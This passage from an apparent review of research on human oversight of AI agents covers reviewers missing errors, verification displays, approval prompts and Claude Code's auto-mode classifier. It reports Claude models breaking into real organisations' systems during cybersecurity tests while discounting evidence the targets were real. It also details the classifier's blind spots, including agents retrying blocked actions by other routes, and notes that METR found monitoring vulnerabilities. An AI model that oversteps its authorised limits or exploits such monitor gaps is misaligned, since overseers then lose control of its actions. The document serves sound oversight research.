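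Pista also combined many features, including a list of suggested requirements that users could edit before the agent started. Several participants credited this list with revealing discrepancies, so some of the benefit may have come from clarifying the task rather than reviewing the steps. Both tasks were short enough to finish in 15 minutes, and users might be much less willing to pause at every important step in a run that lasts hours.

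### Where checking breaks down

A larger study from October 2026 helps explain why people who do check still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic test in two, and passed the test but contained a silent defect in two. The researchers had told participants that the test covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, so they were reviewing the agent's work rather than a long action trace.

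Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded.

The researchers followed each case through the stages of a successful check. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

| Stage | Cases, of 71 | Share of previous stage |
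|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required test | 65 | 92% |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 62% |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop-off came when they chose what to check. In 23 cases they made only a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its code.

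One task required the agent to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the faulty code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To think of that test, a person has to ask what could be wrong with this particular result. Similarly, a user checking the train fare needs only one screenshot if they ask whether the agent got the right day, but may read the whole trace and miss the date if they ask only whether it looks right.

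Developers seem to rely on general checks at work too. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 developers reported using spot checks, and some also treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1 per cent of the software practitioners surveyed said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky. One interviewee thought that following an agent too closely defeated the purpose of having one.

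In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, skill in Python made a difference, but experience with agents did not. Beginners in Python fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent. People took nearly twice as long when they found the defect (10.8 minutes) as when they missed it (5.8 minutes), though some of the extra time must have gone on fixing it.

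People also improved after the researchers showed them how their solutions to three tasks had done. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They were no more likely to make extra checks than before, but their checks were better aimed and they understood the results better. Practice with the tasks could explain some of this improvement.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the agent's code had failed the test, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the pattern holds, one success is enough to undo the effect of a failure, and most of an agent's errors will come after a long run of successes.

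## Displays designed to make people check

People who review an agent's work often check the wrong thing or nothing at all, and several research groups have designed displays to change that. The designs address different premises of the case for provenance displays. Software that tests each quotation against its source makes the record more reliable. Interfaces that put a claim beside its evidence, and cues that mark uncertain claims, are meant to get more people to inspect the record. Questions that users must answer before they continue are meant to improve their judgement, and pauses like Pista's give them time to act. Any of these could reduce overreliance by helping people tell right results from wrong ones, which raises d′, or by making them more suspicious of every result, which moves only the criterion.

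### Claims beside their evidence

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tried to make checking easier for researchers who ask a language model about scientific papers. Their software first splits each paper into short factual claims and attaches to each claim the sentences that most resemble it. When a user asks a question, one model writes the answer and another splits it into claims and matches them to claims in the papers. Teal cards show the claims that match. Red cards show relevant claims that the answer left out, which ordinary citations can't reveal.

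The matching can go wrong. In tests on two sets of scientific text, the software found 62 per cent of the claims it should have extracted from one set and 88 per cent from the other. A claim in an answer may therefore look unsupported only because the software missed the matching claim in the paper.

The researchers tested PaperTrail on 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each person edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary links to source passages. Average trust in the model was 4.22 out of 7 with the links and 3.68 with PaperTrail (d = 0.44, a little under half a standard deviation). Reliance hardly differed, averaging 0.73 with the links and 0.75 with PaperTrail on a scale where 1 means the person left the draft untouched. People also found PaperTrail harder to use.

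Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer three explanations for why people trusted the model less but edited no more:

- Learning the new interface took attention away from editing.
- People may have distrusted the model but trusted an interface that exposed its faults.
- PaperTrail may have raised some people's trust and lowered others', so that changes in their editing cancelled out.

The participants' comments best support lack of time as the explanation. They had about 20 minutes per draft, and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to answer a question. More than half complained of time pressure, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint."

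The researchers measured reliance by counting changed words, which may also have hidden a benefit. Correcting three wrong figures in a draft would lower the reliance score by only a point or two, while rewriting its style could lower it much more. Nobody scored the finished drafts for accuracy, so the experiment shows that PaperTrail made people more suspicious, but not whether they caught more errors.

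Regular users would get past the learning stage, but they would still have to wait, and many checks aren't worth 90 seconds of a user's time.

### Coloured marks on quotations

In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had software do part of the checking. Their assistant answers questions about climate research with quotations from a fixed set of documents. The software searches for each quotation in its source and underlines it in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial one and red for a weak one. Clicking the quotation opens the source at the right place.

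Twenty-six creative professionals developed story ideas with and without the coloured, clickable quotations. Both versions had numbered citation badges that opened the source. Trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7 with the quotations.

The researchers also report that people hovered over citations about six times as often in the coloured version, 21.4 times each compared with 3.5. But 525 of the 555 hovers in the coloured version were on underlines, which the other version didn't have. Total hovers on the badges fell from about 90 to 30. People opened sources 2.58 times on average with the colours and 1.77 times without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The rise in hovers is therefore weak evidence that people compared more quotations with their sources.

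The colours directed attention well. Among the 18 people who hovered over both kinds of underline, each low-confidence one received 3.24 hovers on average, compared with 0.86 for each high-confidence one. The warnings were also accurate. The software gave 84 of the 1,340 quotations a yellow or red line, and 79 of those were wrong while five were good. Of the wrong ones, 37 were invented, 36 had the wrong source and 6 were paraphrases.

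That is a promising way to improve discrimination, but the researchers did not measure how many bad quotations people rejected or review the 1,256 quotations with green lines. A green line means only that the words appear in the source. The source may still be wrong, or the quotation may not support the user's point. One participant called the assistant's answers about hydrogen misleading and factually incorrect, and comparing wording would not reveal that problem.

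The proportion of good and bad signals may explain why trust rose here but fell with PaperTrail. About 94 per cent of the underlines were green, while PaperTrail listed omissions in red beside its answers. If that explanation is right, trust in the coloured version could rise even among people who checked nothing.

Coloured marks should stay effective in daily use for longer than displays that require effort from the user, because the software does the matching even when the user is bored. But people may stop opening anything marked in green.

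### Cues that admit doubt

A system can also prompt people to check by admitting that it may be wrong. In an experiment with 404 people, *I'm Not Sure, But* found that first-person expressions of doubt, like the one in its title, made people less likely to agree with a system's answers to medical questions and more accurate overall. Trusting all of the system's answers less could produce both results if the system was wrong often enough, so the results alone do not show that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

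In *Keeping Agents Honest*, Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) studied what people do after such a cue, using an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. They argue that cues motivate people to verify answers, and they found positive effects on user experience. People who checked an answer through the agent's own explanation found the process more seamless than people who checked its sources, but they reported lower trust and reliance.

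This is surprising, because explanations often persuade people. Reading the explanation may have exposed weak reasoning, or a relevant-looking source may have reassured people without supporting the answer. If people chose how to check, those who already had doubts may also have preferred the explanation. Lower trust is an improvement only if the answers deserved less trust. The reported results cover trust, reliance and experience but not accuracy, so they are no reason to replace sources with explanations.

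Other researchers have tried to show which part of an answer is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people, who each saw eight difficult medical questions with AI answers. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty marks. The other groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step in a diagram, or red shading on words that the model had been less likely to generate. Everyone could open links and search the web. d′ and the criterion are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

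| | No marks | One score | Scores on steps | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| User accuracy | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| d′ | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| Criterion | −0.49 | −0.43 | −0.48 | −0.69 |

None of the marks made people reliably more accurate or better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Shaded words made people more willing to accept answers in general, although a warning should make them less willing.

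Scores on reasoning steps were meant to encourage checking, but they reduced it. People clicked a link for 31.8 per cent of questions, compared with 55.7 per cent without marks, and searched the web for 24.7 per cent, compared with 34.2 per cent. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. The searches people did make were better targeted, covering 33.9 per cent of questions when the AI was wrong and 15.7 per cent when it was right. People saved effort with no detectable loss of accuracy.

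The quality of the scores may explain the lack of benefit, and better scores might help more. The researchers deliberately kept answers where the model was confident but wrong, because real models often make such errors.

Whether a cue keeps working depends on how well it separates good results from bad ones. *Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making* treats cues as part of a repeated interaction in which users gradually settle on rules for when to accept and when to verify. Suppose five of an agent's 100 results are wrong, and it expresses doubt about 30 results, including four of the wrong ones. The chance of an error is 13 per cent for the doubtful results and 1.4 per cent for the others. If an error costs $20 and a check catches half of errors, checking a doubtful result is worth $1.33 and checking one of the others is worth 14 cents. A user has good reason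 to keep responding to that cue. If the agent expressed doubt at random, both groups would average 5 per cent errors, and an attentive user would learn to ignore the cue.

### Making people think before they accept

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a hasty diagnosis. Researchers call such techniques cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

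Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, people had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. When the AI was wrong, people with the forcing designs chose the ingredient it suggested 48 per cent of the time and the right one 27 per cent of the time, compared with 64 and 8 per cent for those who saw the suggestion immediately. But people with no AI chose the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs removed only part of the harm from bad advice.

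Overall accuracy at finding the ingredient barely changed, at 57 per cent with forcing and 56 without it. By a rough calculation from these figures, accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72 to 67 per cent, while d′ rose from 0.22 to 0.49 and the criterion moved from −0.47 to −0.19. Forcing seems to have made people more suspicious of the advice and somewhat better at judging it. Some may also have avoided bad advice only because they never clicked the button.

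People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted the system slightly less and were slightly less inclined to use it often, but those differences could be due to chance. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system less.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who do not, though the gap depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, only the first group became reliably better at choosing both the ingredient and its best replacement. The two groups made nearly the same gain at finding the ingredient alone, with the first improving from 8 to 29 per cent and the second from 9 to 26. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions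 about the risk of violence.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested whether such designs improve people's judgement or only make them accept less advice. They gave 400 people two logic questions from a law-school entrance test and two photographs of jars of chickpeas or jellybeans to count. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. One group saw a standing reminder to verify the advice. Another saw uncertain words highlighted, and a third saw reasoning that did not state the final answer.

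The table covers only cases in the logic questions where the person had first disagreed with the advice. The last three rows are calculated from the published figures.

| | Plain advice | Reminder | Highlighted words | Answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice followed | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Bad advice followed | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| d′ | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Criterion | −0.28 | −0.20 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

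Highlighting reduced overreliance mainly by making people more suspicious, so they followed less good advice as well as less bad advice. Only the reminder significantly improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. Appropriate reliance was measured as the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice. The researchers made 12 such comparisons, counting three ways of scoring the jar estimates, so one positive result could easily be due to chance.

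In the jar task, leaving the final estimate out of the advice made people more suspicious of it but no better at telling good advice from bad. The share who moved towards good advice fell from 91 to 67 per cent, and the share who moved towards bad advice fell from 85 to 57 per cent. d′, which measures how well people told the two apart, was 0.30 with plain advice and 0.26 without the final estimate. People had to do the last calculation themselves, and some apparently ignored the advice instead.

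Bo and colleagues acknowledge that answering alone first is a form of forcing, so their comparison group also received some of the treatment. They also warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unnecessary. The reminder was the same on every answer, so it did not indicate which ones were wrong. Its effect on two logic questions is little evidence of how it would affect someone who sees it 50 times a day.

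Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) later tested forced questions about an AI's plan in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft, and planted an error in three of the plans: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. Before giving feedback, some people had to identify an assumption behind a step, some had to say what would happen if an important step changed, some had to do both, and the rest did neither.

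People who identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans and rejected the fewest sound ones, which suggests better judgement. However, the only reliable difference in overreliance was between them and the people who answered the what-if question. They did not clearly do better than people who answered no questions. People who answered the what-if question accepted the most faulty plans, even though that question was rated as more helpful.

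An adjusted analysis in the paper gives the opposite result, with assumption questions lowering the odds of accurate feedback by 55 per cent. It also shows people being more accurate on faulty plans than on sound ones, which contradicts the raw results. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. If they did, the adjusted figures would show more accurate feedback with assumption questions than with no questions.

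Asking people to name an assumption makes them work more actively than giving them the ready-made lists that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added to action traces, and it directs their attention more precisely than a general reminder does. Two-sided explanations also direct attention to possible faults, but they supply the objections. Asking about one step, however, can't easily reveal that another is missing, and people who have to answer a question for every plan may start choosing any plausible option just to continue.

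### Planted errors, spot checks and training

Reviewers seldom learn which errors they have missed. An organisation can measure how many they miss by planting known errors in the work they review and removing them afterwards. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.13. They caught 29 per cent of two-point errors and 55 per cent of four-point errors. They rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, so a missed error did not necessarily affect their own work.

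Planted errors can also be used to estimate how many real ones remain. If a reviewer catches 44 per cent of the planted errors and finds 11 real ones, the work probably contained 25 real errors (11 ÷ 0.44), of which the reviewer missed 14. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

That assumption can fail for omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested AI reviewers on them. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were passages Litvak had deleted. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system that objected to everything could have scored well. A test of human reviewers should include both omissions and correct results.

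Planted errors might also make people check more. In the earlier example of a reviewer paid for each error caught, the bonus needed to make checking worthwhile rose as errors became rarer. Planting errors that earn the same bonus would lower the amount needed. More frequent errors should also counter the tendency to miss rare ones. That tendency arises largely because people require stronger evidence before calling something an error when errors are rare, so planting errors would probably make reviewers suitably more suspicious without making them better at telling errors from correct work.

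Random spot checks give a weaker incentive as agents improve. Suppose a manager audits a share v of the results that a reviewer has accepted and charges a penalty F for each missed error. With p, s and c as before, checking pays for the reviewer only when

v·p·s·F > c

If the manager audits one result in ten, the penalty must exceed $200 when 5 per cent of results are wrong and $2,000 when 0.5 per cent are. Planted errors avoid this problem because the manager controls how common they are. They suit a workplace better than a consumer product, where an agent that showed a false fare on purpose would have to correct it before the user paid.

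Training could improve discrimination itself if it teaches people what to look for. Participants in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues improved after feedback, which is encouraging, and planted errors could provide the same feedback at work. General lessons about bias may help less. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which forcing functions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than educational strategies did.

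### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Premise it targets | Trust | Accuracy or error detection | Judgement or suspicion? | Daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims matched to evidence (Martin-Boyle and colleagues) | Inspection | Fell | No accuracy measure; editing unchanged | Suspicion | Doubtful while answers take 90 seconds |
| Coloured quotations (Xu, Zhao and colleagues) | True record, inspection | Rose | 79 of 84 warnings correct; no measure of users' accuracy | Could improve judgement | Good, but green may reassure |
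| Expressions of doubt (Asisof and colleagues) | Inspection | Lower after checking explanations than after checking sources | No accuracy result | Unclear | Depends on how well doubt predicts errors |
| Uncertainty marks (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Inspection | No clear change | No clear change | Neither; shaded words raised acceptance | Doubtful while models are confidently wrong |
| Delay, or deciding first (Buçinca and colleagues) | Judgement | Slightly lower, perhaps by chance | Fewer AI errors accepted; overall accuracy unchanged | Probably both | Users may resent the effort |
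| Standing reminder (Bo and colleagues) | Judgement | No clear change | Better reliance on one of two tasks | Perhaps judgement | Likely to fade |
| Questions about assumptions (Ghosh and colleagues) | Judgement | No clear result | Better than what-if questions, not clearly better than none | Perhaps judgement | Answers may become routine |
| Planted errors (*EduPanel*) | Inspection | No clear result | Experts caught 44%, with 10% false alarms | Measures both; may restore suspicion | Promising for paid reviewers |

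## Approving actions one by one, and review by someone other than the user

Noticing an error does little good once an agent has sent the email or deleted the files, so approval prompts are meant to give the user time to act first. But in usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users nearly always approve. In a test with dangerous commands, most people approved those too, while a second model blocked most of the same commands.

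### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code showed approval prompts by default until August 2026. Users accepted 93 per cent of them in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent by August, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the August figure as a sign that many users click "reflexively".

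An approval rate is weak evidence of that, because most commands are safe and approving a safe command is correct. If a share r of commands is safe, and users approve a share H of the safe ones and F of the dangerous ones, then

approval rate = r·H + (1 − r)·F

Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and users refuse 3 per cent of the safe ones, perhaps because they want the work done differently. They would approve 96.9 per cent of all requests if they caught every dangerous command and 97.0 per cent if they caught none, so the approval rate is a poor measure of how well they catch dangerous commands.

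Dangerous commands seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and users presumably wanted many of those.

The rise from 93 to 97 per cent is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, but newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the mix of users may have changed.

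Users' settings are better evidence that people find the prompts a nuisance, because people change settings deliberately. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether. The approval rate covers only the prompts that people still saw.

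### The test with dangerous commands

To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what was described as a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

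Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier model decides whether to allow each action. The counts of 137 and 110 in the table are calculated from the published figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89 per cent. Asking the testers to approve every command would have added little protection beyond the classifier, since they caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier missed.

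Testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The drop may be due to fatigue, or to complacency after a long run of safe commands. If the vendor did not randomise when the dangerous command appeared, testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before seeing it. But even early in a session, testers missed about 83 per cent of dangerous commands, so fatigue from the prompts cannot be the main reason they missed them.

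Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused safe commands, so their ability to tell safe commands from dangerous ones (d′) is uncertain. If they refused 3 per cent of safe commands, as Claude Code users do, their d′ was about 0.78 and their criterion −1.49, meaning they could recognise danger to some extent but were extremely inclined to approve. An earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary commands. At that rate, its d′ in this test would be about 3.9.

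Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. The figures come from the announcement that made auto mode the default for most individual and team customers, which also reports that business customers using the feature complete about 25 per cent more code changes. The test also favoured the classifier, because its rules describe plainly dangerous commands. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. People protecting their own work would probably have caught more than 13.6 per cent. But they would need to do far better to match the classifier, and the testers should have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated.

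Anthropic's second comparison is weaker. The company took real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The safety systems may also have flagged harmless sessions more often in one mode than in the other.

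### Where users do pay attention

According to Anthropic, the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3 per cent of permission requests. People who read a plan are therefore more likely to find something to object to, so someone with limited attention has good reason to focus on the plan.

Plans also cover decisions that users see as their own. In a separate analysis of coding sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

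The 39 per cent figure shows that users do not approve everything they are shown. It does not show that they catch errors in plans, since many rejections may come from people who changed their minds or wanted something else. In He and colleagues' experiment, people mostly trusted flawed plans that read well.

Users also supervise agents without answering prompts. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with no approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is Claude's work between one user message and the next.) Anthropic suggests that users move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

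Interruptions rise partly because users who stop approving each action can no longer correct the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steer new users towards approvals.

The experienced users may also have been unlike other users from the start. The data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published the study in February 2026 had averaged about five a day.

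Many interruptions have nothing to do with mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32 per cent of cases, because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent, and because they already had enough help in 7 per cent. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they supply context or a correction in about 3 per cent of turns.

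Users may intervene less because the agent makes fewer mistakes, not because they supervise it less well. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Watching an agent works only while someone is present, and some turns are long. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1 per cent lasted more than 45 minutes. Human involvement also seems to fall as tasks get harder. On Anthropic's API, humans were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labelled them as involving a human when they didn't.

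Agents can also ask for help. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking helps when the model is unsure, but the agent in the train example was sure it had selected Friday, so it had nothing to ask.

### Which actions deserve a prompt

People want approval prompts for some actions much more than for others. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students rated each of five tasks on five-point scales.

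| Task | Wanted to approve first | Trust | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 2.85 | 3.90 | 4.80 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 4.65 | 3.10 | 3.70 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 2.50 | 3.95 | 4.70 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 2.55 | 3.85 | 4.30 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 2.40 | 3.80 | 4.80 |

All 20 students complained that the agent sent the email without showing it to them first. One had told OpenClaw to send the message once it was written, but still thought a person should review it first. The assignment check had higher stakes, yet few students wanted to approve it in advance, because the agent only gave advice and they could verify the file themselves.

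Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want control over actions that they can't undo and that others will see. They acknowledge that the email task also differed from the others in other ways. Students thought the agent had done worst on the email, so doubts about the writing may explain some of the demand for approval.

Prompts would be rare if they were limited to irreversible actions. A typical coding session has about four turns, or 40 actions if each turn has ten. If 0.8 per cent of those were irreversible, the user would see a prompt about once every three sessions. The 0.8 per cent figure comes from a broader set of agents, but even a rate five times higher would mean fewer than two prompts per session.

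Rare prompts should at least avoid the decline that the testers showed after 50 prompts, but they would not fix the low catch rate at the start. A prompt for an email can show the whole message, which its author is well placed to judge, whereas a shell command may mean little to the person approving it. Wanting to approve an action is also different from noticing what is wrong with it, which the students never had to do.

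### A second model that checks every command

A record can prevent errors even if the user never reads it, as long as someone or something else reads it in time. In auto mode, for example, the classifier checks actions, including shell commands and web requests, before they run. The exceptions are file reads and edits inside the user's project, which skip the check because users can review and undo the edits later.

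The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not what the agent wrote about those commands. Anthropic removes that text so that the agent can't "talk the classifier into making a bad call". The classifier therefore relies on recorded rather than narrated provenance. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tool outputs, the classifier did worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

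The check has two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter that is biased towards blocking. If the filter flags a problem, the model reviews the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

| | Ordinary commands blocked (10,000) | Real unauthorised actions missed (52) | Invented data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

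The second stage removes most false alarms but increases misses. The 17 per cent figure is the most relevant to accidents, but it comes from about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

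Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 commands are dangerous. At these rates, the classifier would block 83 of them along with about 400 safe ones, so only about one block in six would be justified. A person reviewing warnings that were wrong so often would soon stop taking them seriously. Repeated false alarms don't make the classifier less strict, and each one usually leads to just a single retry, because the agent looks for another way to do the task. The user is asked to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

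This kind of review is much narrower than checking an agent's results. In the train example, a classifier like this one would receive the user's request and the click on the calendar, but not the page with Saturday's date, because Anthropic removes tool outputs. The click is harmless, so it would go through. Without tool outputs, the classifier also cannot check whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" looked up the ID or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation because tool outputs can contain hidden instructions from attackers.

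Anthropic has become more confident in auto mode. At launch, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the feature in isolated environments. By August it was the default for many customers, although Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic has also said that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who really examines every command. Automated monitoring also has gaps. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities (METR, 2026).

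### Developers who compare many runs

The people who build an agent can use its logs to find faults that no single user would recognise as a pattern. Suppose a calendar fault affects 2 per cent of fare searches, and a developer who reads an affected log spots the fault half the time. The chance of finding it somewhere in n logs is

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.5)ⁿ

For 100 logs, that is 63 per cent. Finding an error once can then lead to a fix for every user. The method does little to catch one-off errors, which affect a single user and will probably not be in the sample.

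Developers still need help with logs that run to thousands of lines. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, describe a prototype that turns a log into a graph of what depended on what. A log lists steps in order of time, so it can separate two related steps by dozens of unrelated ones. AgentTrails instead connects each action to the files and values that it used and produced. It links an earlier output eⱼ to a later action aᵢ if

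K(eⱼ) ∩ refs(aᵢ) ≠ ∅, with j < i

Here K(eⱼ) is the set of names that identify the output, such as a file name or web address, and refs(aᵢ) is the set of names in the later action's inputs. If step 3 saves "fares.csv" and step 20 opens it, the graph links the two steps. Looser matches, such as a shared search term, count only as candidate links. A language model can propose changes to the graph, but the software rejects any that would make an action depend on something that happened later. The software keeps exact links, candidates and the model's changes distinct, so a developer can see how strong the evidence for each link is.

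AgentTrails can also merge the graphs of several runs. In one demonstration, Wu and colleagues compared three attempts at a genetics task. The best run went straight from the data to the analysis, while the two lower-scoring runs included steps that contributed nothing to the main path. A developer could use this comparison to shorten the agent's work or rewrite its instructions.

In the train example, such a graph could connect the £38 in the final report to the page that loaded after the calendar click. It would not flag the date as wrong, so the developer would still have to read that page. Wu and colleagues have not tested whether developers find more faults with the graph than with an ordinary log. To start measuring how accurate the graphs are, they have marked the 234 correct links in ten logs by hand.

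### Audits of stored transcripts

Companies can search their stored records afterwards, but the search can miss things, as a user can. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

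Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for such cases. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The company had used an AI agent to decide which transcripts to include, and the agent overlooked a batch from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the batch in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January.

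Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first selected the 9.2 million, or about 2 per cent, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

No human staff could read 9.2 million transcripts, so a model had to do most of the reading. The result is reassuring only to the extent that the first pass selected the right 2 per cent and Claude could recognise bad behaviour by other Claude models. A model may share the blind spots of the models it reviews. In the four incidents, Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems it was attacking were real, and a reviewer with the same tendency could excuse the same conduct.

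An outside reviewer reduces that risk. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. Preparing for METR's review had already exposed the missing batch before METR read any of it.

The January incident was discovered at least six months after it happened, too late to stop the agent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a newer classifier that runs during the tests. If a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

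### Legal duties to keep logs and oversee systems

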